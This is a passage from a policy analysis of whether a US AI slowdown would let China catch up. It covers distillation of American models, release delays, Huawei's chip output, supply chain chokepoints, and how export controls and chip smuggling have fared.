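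The experimental evidence behind the estimates is limited too. Epoch AI found that the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other techniques probably contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. A threefold saving would be worth about 5.2 months and a fivefold saving about 7.5, so IFP's estimate is reasonable but could easily be off by a month or two in either direction.

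mtslive, in *America First*, a newsletter essay that argues for unilateral pacing and admits to being speculative, suggests measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Without such a measure, nobody can say precisely how a slowdown would affect China.

For a rough estimate, suppose copying always recovers half of the lead that compute alone would give, as in IFP's estimate, and China's own work continues at the usual rate. If American companies forgo six months of progress, the lead from compute falls from 13 months to seven, and the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5. They lose three months of their lead, half of what they would lose if China's overall progress continued at its old speed.

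| American progress forgone | Lead if China keeps its old speed | Lead if copying always recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | China 2.5 months ahead | 2 months |
| 12 months | China 5.5 months ahead | 0.5 months |

In the last column, China catches up after 13 months, close to AI Futures Project's guess of a year. The same rule changes the conclusion about that group's 5% ration on research compute. If companies now spend half their compute on research, the ration would eventually set their progress back by 10.8 months. The United States would fall about four months behind China if China kept its old speed, but would stay about one month ahead if China depended on copying. If the American advantage in compute is only 5 to 1, though, the lead from compute is only 7.5 months,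 and the United States falls behind in both cases.

The table probably understates how much of its lead the US would lose in a short slowdown. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on the market for some months before they ran out of things to copy, so China might at first advance almost as fast as before.

Better defences against distillation would lengthen America's lead but make China's speed less dependent on America's. If copying ended completely, the lead would grow towards 13 months, and each month of progress the United States gave up would shorten it by a full month. After giving up six months, the United States would still be seven months ahead, compared with 3.5 months if copying continued.

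### Why a release delay is different

A compute cap slows American companies and, through them, the Chinese companies that copy their models, while a delay before public release slows only the supply of models to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of companies holding their models for an extra six months. If fast-following gains Chinese companies about six months, the delay cancels roughly that gain, and the true gap may stay the same or even widen.

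The visible gap could shrink at the same time. Suppose American companies are really nine months ahead but release models two months after finishing them, so the public gap is seven months. If they instead waited eight months to release models and stayed nine months ahead, the public gap would be one month. Officials who watched only public benchmarks would think China had almost caught up, and might repeal the rule while it was working.

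How well a delay would work depends on how many Chinese companies need new American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a writer who had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, criticizes Americans for treating three companies' conduct as the practice of a whole country. It also questions confident predictions that limited releases will end distillation.

A release delay also does less for safety than a cap. It gives testers time to find out whether customers could misuse a model, but it does not slow research inside the company. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. Amodei's proposed wait also covers internal use, but it would give up part of the lead. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on compute, so that the delays preserve some of the lead that the limits would otherwise use up.

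### Could China advance without American help?

Chinese companies do original work. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. American companies have adopted several Chinese techniques. Epoch AI still doubts that companies with little compute will innovate faster than those with a lot. Testing new ideas takes compute, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. The largest advances of recent years, such as the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

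Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the strongest recent evidence that rivals would keep advancing. In July 2026 it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, and Sacks argued that such progress showed America must not slow itself down with excessive regulation. His conclusion follows only if Moonshot built K3 with little help from American models, which is disputed. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but published no proof. According to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, too short a time to train such a model. This somewhat weakens the specific charge, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from earlier versions of Claude.

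China's other advantages would probably not speed it up much during a slowdown. Qian considers electricity, data and talent in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Chinese surveillance produces a great deal of raw data, but frontier gains increasingly come from later stages of training that need specialised data. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

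Leading figures in the Chinese industry were cautious as well. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Both presumably assumed that American companies would continue at full speed, so neither was predicting how China would do if those companies slowed down.

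The greater danger for the United States is that its rival learns to lead. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let the company keep closing the gap but make it hard "to truly surpass". AI Under Heaven compares distillation with chipmaking in the Soviet Union, where engineers had orders to copy American chips exactly and so stayed behind.

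Zhang acknowledged that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind. The ban is the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when a Chinese developer stops copying, and the result supports the idea that copying matters. But it involves one rich company over a few months, and the setback could be temporary. Beren argues that Chinese experts could write the training data that companies now take from American models, and that companies distil mainly because it is much cheaper and easier. A long American slowdown, or very good defences, would give other companies a reason to follow ByteDance.

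Automated research could also make followers more independent. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. A Chinese company whose AI could do this would need American models less. But some Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that such self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies that rely on distillation will lack.

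These risks grow with the length of the slowdown. Chinese companies could hardly rebuild their research around original work in response to a 60-day wait, but they could during a cap lasting several years.

### Would Beijing slow its own companies?

China's existing security assessments apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, and they largely do not cover training. The government may now go further. Its commerce ministry reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controlling exports of model weights, a model's trained parameters. Trivium China, a research firm, says Beijing is balancing the aims of competitive models, security and control. Such export controls would keep strong Chinese models away from foreigners, but they would not slow the companies building those models.

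Beijing would face a harder choice if a Chinese model were as good at hacking as Mythos. The American government responded to Mythos with what ChinaTalk calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and ChinaTalk asks whether Xi Jinping would license such models, lock them down or let companies continue. Beijing would have its own reasons to be careful, because Chinese banks and power grids also run on software with undiscovered flaws. But even if companies needed a licence to release a model, they could still train the next one at full speed.

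AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to go safely, which would create an international regime without a treaty. As in any assurance game, this works only if China believes that the danger is real and that the United States is really holding back.

*US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports on Global Times interviews with Chinese commentators. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that "no company will actually slow down" and says each wants the others to do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage. State media choose whom they quote, so these remarks are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think about the risks.

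But Amodei's plan gives some grounds for such suspicions, because its chip controls and its crackdown on distillation are meant to keep China behind. These measures make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they may also make China less willing to join in. Qian found on a visit to Washington that nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough, and that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A Chinese official who heard the same thing would have little reason to expect the United States to hold back if China did.

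Washington could make its restraint easier to believe by letting outsiders verify it and by saying in advance what Chinese action would lead it to relax its controls. None of Beijing's reported plans would limit AI training. Until that changes, the United States can expect a slowdown in China mainly because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

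## How concentrated is the chip supply chain, and how long will it stay so?

Chinese AI companies depend on other countries for chips as well as for models to copy. A handful of companies outside China supply nearly everything that goes into the most advanced AI chips, and most of them are in the United States or in countries that rely on it for their security. Supporters of regulation argue that the United States can therefore slow down without losing its lead. Their argument depends on what this concentration allows Washington to do and how soon China can build its own supply chain.

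### From design to data centre

An advanced AI chip contains one or more logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them and holds data in stacks of memory dies. Different companies design the chip, make the logic dies, produce the memory and join the parts.

American companies do most AI chip design. Epoch AI attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined rated computing power equal to that of 23 million H100s.

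A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has ever made the machines. Less than 1% of the energy from the light source reaches the wafer, CSIS notes, and the first machines cost over $100 million each. A factory without EUV can use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to build up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures, but this is slower and more expensive.

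TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's logic dies and almost all other advanced AI chips. Its process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million.

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's output in 2026.

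Packaging joins the logic to the memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does this for Nvidia too, and by 2028 it plans to make packages 14 times the size of the largest single die it can print, up from 5.5 times in 2026. Larger packages hold more logic and memory, which makes each chip more powerful. Packaging is the stage where China is strongest, because foreign chip companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms for decades.

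A few companies own most of the finished chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Stage | Main suppliers or owners | Based in | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | None in production |
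| Advanced logic | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, just starting |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu |

Each company is subject first to its own government, but American law also applies to many of the foreign ones. The United States claims the right to restrict goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. Washington could therefore forbid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

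### Are chips easier to control than nuclear goods?

Governments have controlled a dangerous technology through its suppliers before. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Their guidelines cover goods designed for nuclear use and "dual-use" goods, such as high-strength steel and precise machine tools, which have ordinary uses but could contribute significantly to building a bomb.

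Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a 2019 count by Doyle that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each nuclear dual-use good it covered. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers. Some nuclear suppliers also work in countries that never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group; King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) lists them. But the companies at the narrowest points of the chip supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

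Belfield and his coauthors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments can control them without affecting most of the electronics trade. A small leak of chips also matters less than a small leak of nuclear material, because a bomb needs only kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, while training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

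But a cluster of only a few chips can run the model once it is trained, as Barnett points out. Chip controls that work well against training therefore do little against a leaked model.

The politics were also easier in the nuclear case. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that keeping the bomb from spreading depended on preventing suppliers from competing for customers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to block a route to the bomb. The two strongest powers shared that goal, whereas with AI chips the second-strongest power is the main target of the controls and has its own chip industry.

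### Three separate claims

Three claims depend on the supply chain being concentrated: that the United States has compute to spare, that it can deny chips to others, and that governments can count chips. They address different premises of the arms-race argument, and one can be false while the others are true, but people often conflate them.

If American laboratories have far more compute than Chinese ones, they can give some up and stay ahead. This counters the premise that China is close enough to overtake them. It holds only if the American advantage in compute is larger than what they give up under the rule, and if more compute continues to produce better models.

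New chip production supports the claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If each doubling of compute gives a lead of 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, a 25-to-1 advantage gives a lead of about 15 months. But Chinese laboratories also use American chips, so the actual lead is smaller, and a rule as strict as the 5% research ration could erase most of it.

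The United States and its allies can refuse to sell chips to a rival, or to a country that would host unregulated development. This counters the arms-race argument's premise that the rival will keep advancing at its old speed. It works only if the supplying governments cooperate and stop most smuggling, and if the rival has no good substitute.

Belfield argues that stockpiling won't help a rival for long, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. But Chinese firms stored over 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to last into 2026, about two years after the controls began.

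Denial also fails if a rival can get by with little compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this objection, crediting DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data and concluding that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. But according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Efficient methods let a company do more with the chips it has, but a competitor with more chips can adopt the same methods. Chatham House is right that denial won't stop Chinese progress altogether. To answer the arms-race argument, though, denial only has to slow that progress by about as much as the rule slows America's.

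If a few factories make all the advanced chips, governments can record where each chip goes and check whether a country is keeping to a shared limit. Regulation could then stop being unilateral, because China would have slowed down too. Belfield thinks a first registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Counting chips requires much more agreement than the other two claims do. None of the six companies is Chinese, so the registry would miss whatever SMIC makes for Huawei unless Beijing opened those factories to inspectors. It would also miss older chips. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

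Denying chips to China can also conflict with counting the chips it has. Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies leave records outside China, but Huawei's don't. Each Chinese chip factory built in response to export controls therefore makes a shared limit on AI compute harder to check.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let countries buy advanced chips only if they accept inspection. China has no such offer today, and it would have less reason to accept one once it could make good chips itself.

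### Could development move somewhere else?

A strict American rule might drive AI development to a third country, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. Such a country would need large numbers of advanced chips, and for now it could get them only from companies that the United States and its allies can influence.

Huawei isn't yet an alternative source. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Writing in late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any company headquartered in China owned and ran a data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. He calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that Washington planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei was making in China that year.

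But that sale weakens the claim, because the United States has been supplying chips to some of the likeliest havens even though it could withhold them. Belfield expects the Emirates or Saudi Arabia to resent losing access if the United States later cuts them off. It can withhold the next generation of chips but cannot easily take back chips already delivered, so it would do better to require matching rules before delivery.

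A law can also cover every data centre that American companies use, including those abroad. Companies that are neither American nor Chinese would need the same few suppliers. So relocation is a weaker objection to regulating alone than China's own progress, at least while Huawei has no chips to spare.

### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

Huawei has beaten most forecasts of its output. McGuire gave two scenarios in December 2025, one based on the high end of public estimates and one he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 matches the aggressive one.

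| Huawei AI chips per year | McGuire, high end of public estimates | McGuire, aggressive | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |

Even in McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. The underestimate of Chinese output is still a reason not to rely on any single forecast.

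Many of these chips also rely on foreign parts. Investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained despite the controls. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips it expects in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that Chinese factories can already produce in volume. The remaining half a million or so would depend on foreign HBM.

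Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits that gap into two factors:

gap in total compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's shortage of memory should ease quickly, but its chips will fall further behind in speed, so more memory alone will not let Huawei catch up. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

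The best chip that Huawei planned for 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

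When a model writes an answer, the chip often waits for data, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, and at those prices both chips provide the same memory speed per dollar.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But communication between distant chips may be slow, and McGuire calculates that even with aggressive production Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027. Huawei's chips are therefore more useful for serving customers than the headline ratio suggests, but linking them helps much less with training the next frontier model at a Chinese laboratory.

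### What holds Chinese factories back?

SMIC has to print its chips without EUV, and many of them don't work. The share that do is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is likelier to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, the yield is 70% for a 137 mm² phone chip and 12% for an 800 mm² die made on the same line. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size used in Huawei's 910C, and 35% for a 400 mm² die, the size used in the 950. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies as it came to depend more on SMIC, even though the 950 is weaker on paper than the 910C.

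SMIC can compensate with volume. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei could use all of it, SMIC could print tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a goal of half a million wafers a month by 2030. These figures suggest that China will have enough logic dies, though not very good ones.

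Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's forecast uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The Polish site Telepolis reported in *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* that CXMT had promised HBM3 for the first half of 2026 but had managed only trial runs. Its foreign competitors were already preparing HBM4.

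In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. If CXMT isn't that supplier, Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 is probably too high.

China's attempts to build EUV machines are harder to judge. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing a prototype that works much like ASML's, with 5-nanometre-class chips planned for 2026 and volume production for 2027 (smaller numbers indicate denser chips). Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 to 7 nanometres until then. The later date is more believable because a prototype still has to be developed into a machine that prints wafers reliably all day. CSIS also warns that China may not follow ASML's path. In the 1980s,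 IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because they wrongly thought optical methods were near their limit.

Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. The company reports that this increased transistor density by 54% in its 2026 phone chip. A large AI chip is much harder to stack, since it gives off far more heat and both layers have to work. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack its own denser dies. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools used for stacking. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

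**Training on Chinese chips.** DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers have rated the Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's real performance.

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is a better result for Huawei. DeepSeek optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Nvidia no early access, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it to customers within hours. But this evidence is about running a model, and it doesn't show that a Chinese company can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

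Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which makes its chips slower in practice, but each large Chinese customer helps Huawei find bugs in it. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

### When does the advantage run out?

Epoch AI tested an optimistic case for China in 2030, with 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. Even if Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would make about seven times as much. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 7-to-1 advantage is a lead of about nine months, which is much less than 15 months but longer than the delay most proposed rules would cause.

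AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls as loosely as before. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The group published that forecast before most of the 2026 evidence, but Epoch AI's more detailed work suggests a similar date.

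A slowdown of a year or two in the late 2020s could therefore rely on the chip advantage. Lifland thinks a pause lasting many years would make the risk very small, but a pause that long could not rely on the advantage unless China had joined it by the 2030s. AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come that late.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

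Critics say the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Before the controls began, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, now puts the share at zero. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China as evidence that Chinese companies are hard to slow down.

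Market share is a poor measure of this, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the home market. That could happen even if Chinese companies had far less compute than they wanted, because there would be little else to buy.

The other side says that self-sufficiency was coming anyway. China's government had made it a goal by 2015, in its industrial plan Made in China 2025, years before the chip controls of October 2022. It also hasn't hurried to buy from American suppliers again. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that the authorities openly recommend domestic chips even though Washington has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, and that disputes over customs and American conditions have blocked deliveries. If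 favoring domestic chips is Beijing's settled policy, relaxing the controls would not make China dependent on Nvidia again. But McGuire thinks China was so short of compute that Beijing's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

Limits on finished chips probably encourage investment in Chinese chips, because they give Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. But limits on chipmaking machines and memory probably make it harder for that investment to produce results. SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022 and was still making Huawei's best AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process in 2026, despite the new demand. Nobody can know what SMIC would have done without the controls, but a lack of tools seems a more likely explanation for this than a lack of motivation.

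Selling China more chips to keep Huawei small also gives China more compute immediately. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government worried about AI in the next few years should put more weight on those chips than on a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. The choice is closer for a government that expects the decisive period to come later.

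### Whose leverage is it?

Most of these chokepoints are outside the United States. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the two largest makers of HBM are South Korean. The Cairo Review argues that Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into the controls against their will, and that both still resist parts of them. The countries' rules also don't always match. Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan both make tools that cut the vertical channels for stacked chips. Export controls cover Lam's tools but not Tokyo Electron's, so a Chinese factory can still buy such tools from Japan.

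Allies also need to know what they are being asked to support, and Chatham House complains that American policy has changed too often for them to plan around it. President Trump scrapped President Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips in May 2025 and later allowed H200 sales to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress worked on stricter rules. If the Dutch government blocks sales to China at Washington's request, it has reason to worry that American companies will soon make such sales themselves.

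Chip companies have a financial interest in selling to China, where Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its revenue. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the controls to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, although Nvidia and its suppliers have continued to grow. China can add to that cost, and by May 2025 it had responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

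These are good reasons to doubt that denial will last. They matter less for the claim that the United States has compute to spare, because American companies already own most of the chips. The US government could limit how those companies use them without Dutch or South Korean agreement.

Even that advantage depends on Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's factories, American companies would keep the chips they had but lose most of their new supply, while SMIC could continue making chips. Like Bauschard, the Cairo Review warns that an American lead could provoke Beijing to move against the island. A credible slowdown would reduce that danger, but tighter limits on China's access to chips might increase it.

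The argument applies much less to other countries. The Netherlands could stop the export of EUV machines, but it has no frontier developers with a large lead. Britain controls none of the stages in the table. If either country capped its own AI compute, it could not rely on a large stock of chips to stay ahead, and it would need US help to deny chips to anyone else.

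## Have chip export controls held in practice?

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and its export controls are the best available test of whether a concentrated supply chain lets a government deny chips to a rival. The controls have held only partly. China has much less compute than it could have bought in a free market, but smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips, Chinese companies have rented others abroad, and the US government has twice allowed sales it had earlier blocked.

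### Why the rules kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first chip rules on October 7, 2022, covering chips and supercomputer parts that could help China modernise its military. A year later BIS tightened the rules to "close loopholes", according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It changed the technical test for a controlled chip, added more chipmaking machines, and extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting round the controls through other countries.

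The next gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many chips many countries could buy. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Sacks was among the rule's critics.

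Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the earlier limits. BIS began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, but the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that the H20 beats the banned H100 at inference. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20.

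In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which McGuire rates at over six times the H20's processing power. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have expected sales of an older chip to slow China's push for independence while keeping the newest chips out of its reach. Since January 2026 BIS has judged each application separately instead of presuming it should be refused. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a company may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to American customers. The chips must also pass independent tests in the United States.

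On November 16, 2026, BIS returned to the problem of renting with a rule that requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that it took effect on November 19. The administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule but ended up restricting the same practice, after companies had another 18 months to build data centres for it.

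### How much compute got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute but 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to other countries, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by each dealer's likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

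The two results are close, but each depends on guesswork. The first relies on Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the missing chips, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

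Stockpiles may have mattered even more. Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through 2024, in breach of American rules. The Institute for Progress estimates that these were enough to make chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 1.1 million H100s. But Huawei will eventually use up this stockpile, and stricter checks on chip factories have made it hard to replace.

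Licensed sales of the H200 were small. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At the 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 per H200, that would be roughly 45,000 to 60,000 chips, or somewhat more if large buyers paid less. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

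Renting was probably the larger channel. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* cites an IFP forecast, made before the November rule, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres and 7% from smuggling. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Even the lower figure is over four times what Nvidia would earn from a year of licensed sales at the autumn rate. The estimate is only a rough guide to how much China rents, because the rule also affects other customers in the five countries. Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other buyers.

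| Source of compute | Size in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies that Huawei obtained | About 1.1 million | Through 2024 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| H20s sold legally | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200s sold under licence | Roughly 45,000 to 60,000 | Quarter to October 25, 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | November 2026 |
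| Chips rented abroad | Nearly a third of China's advanced compute | Forecast for the end of 2027 |

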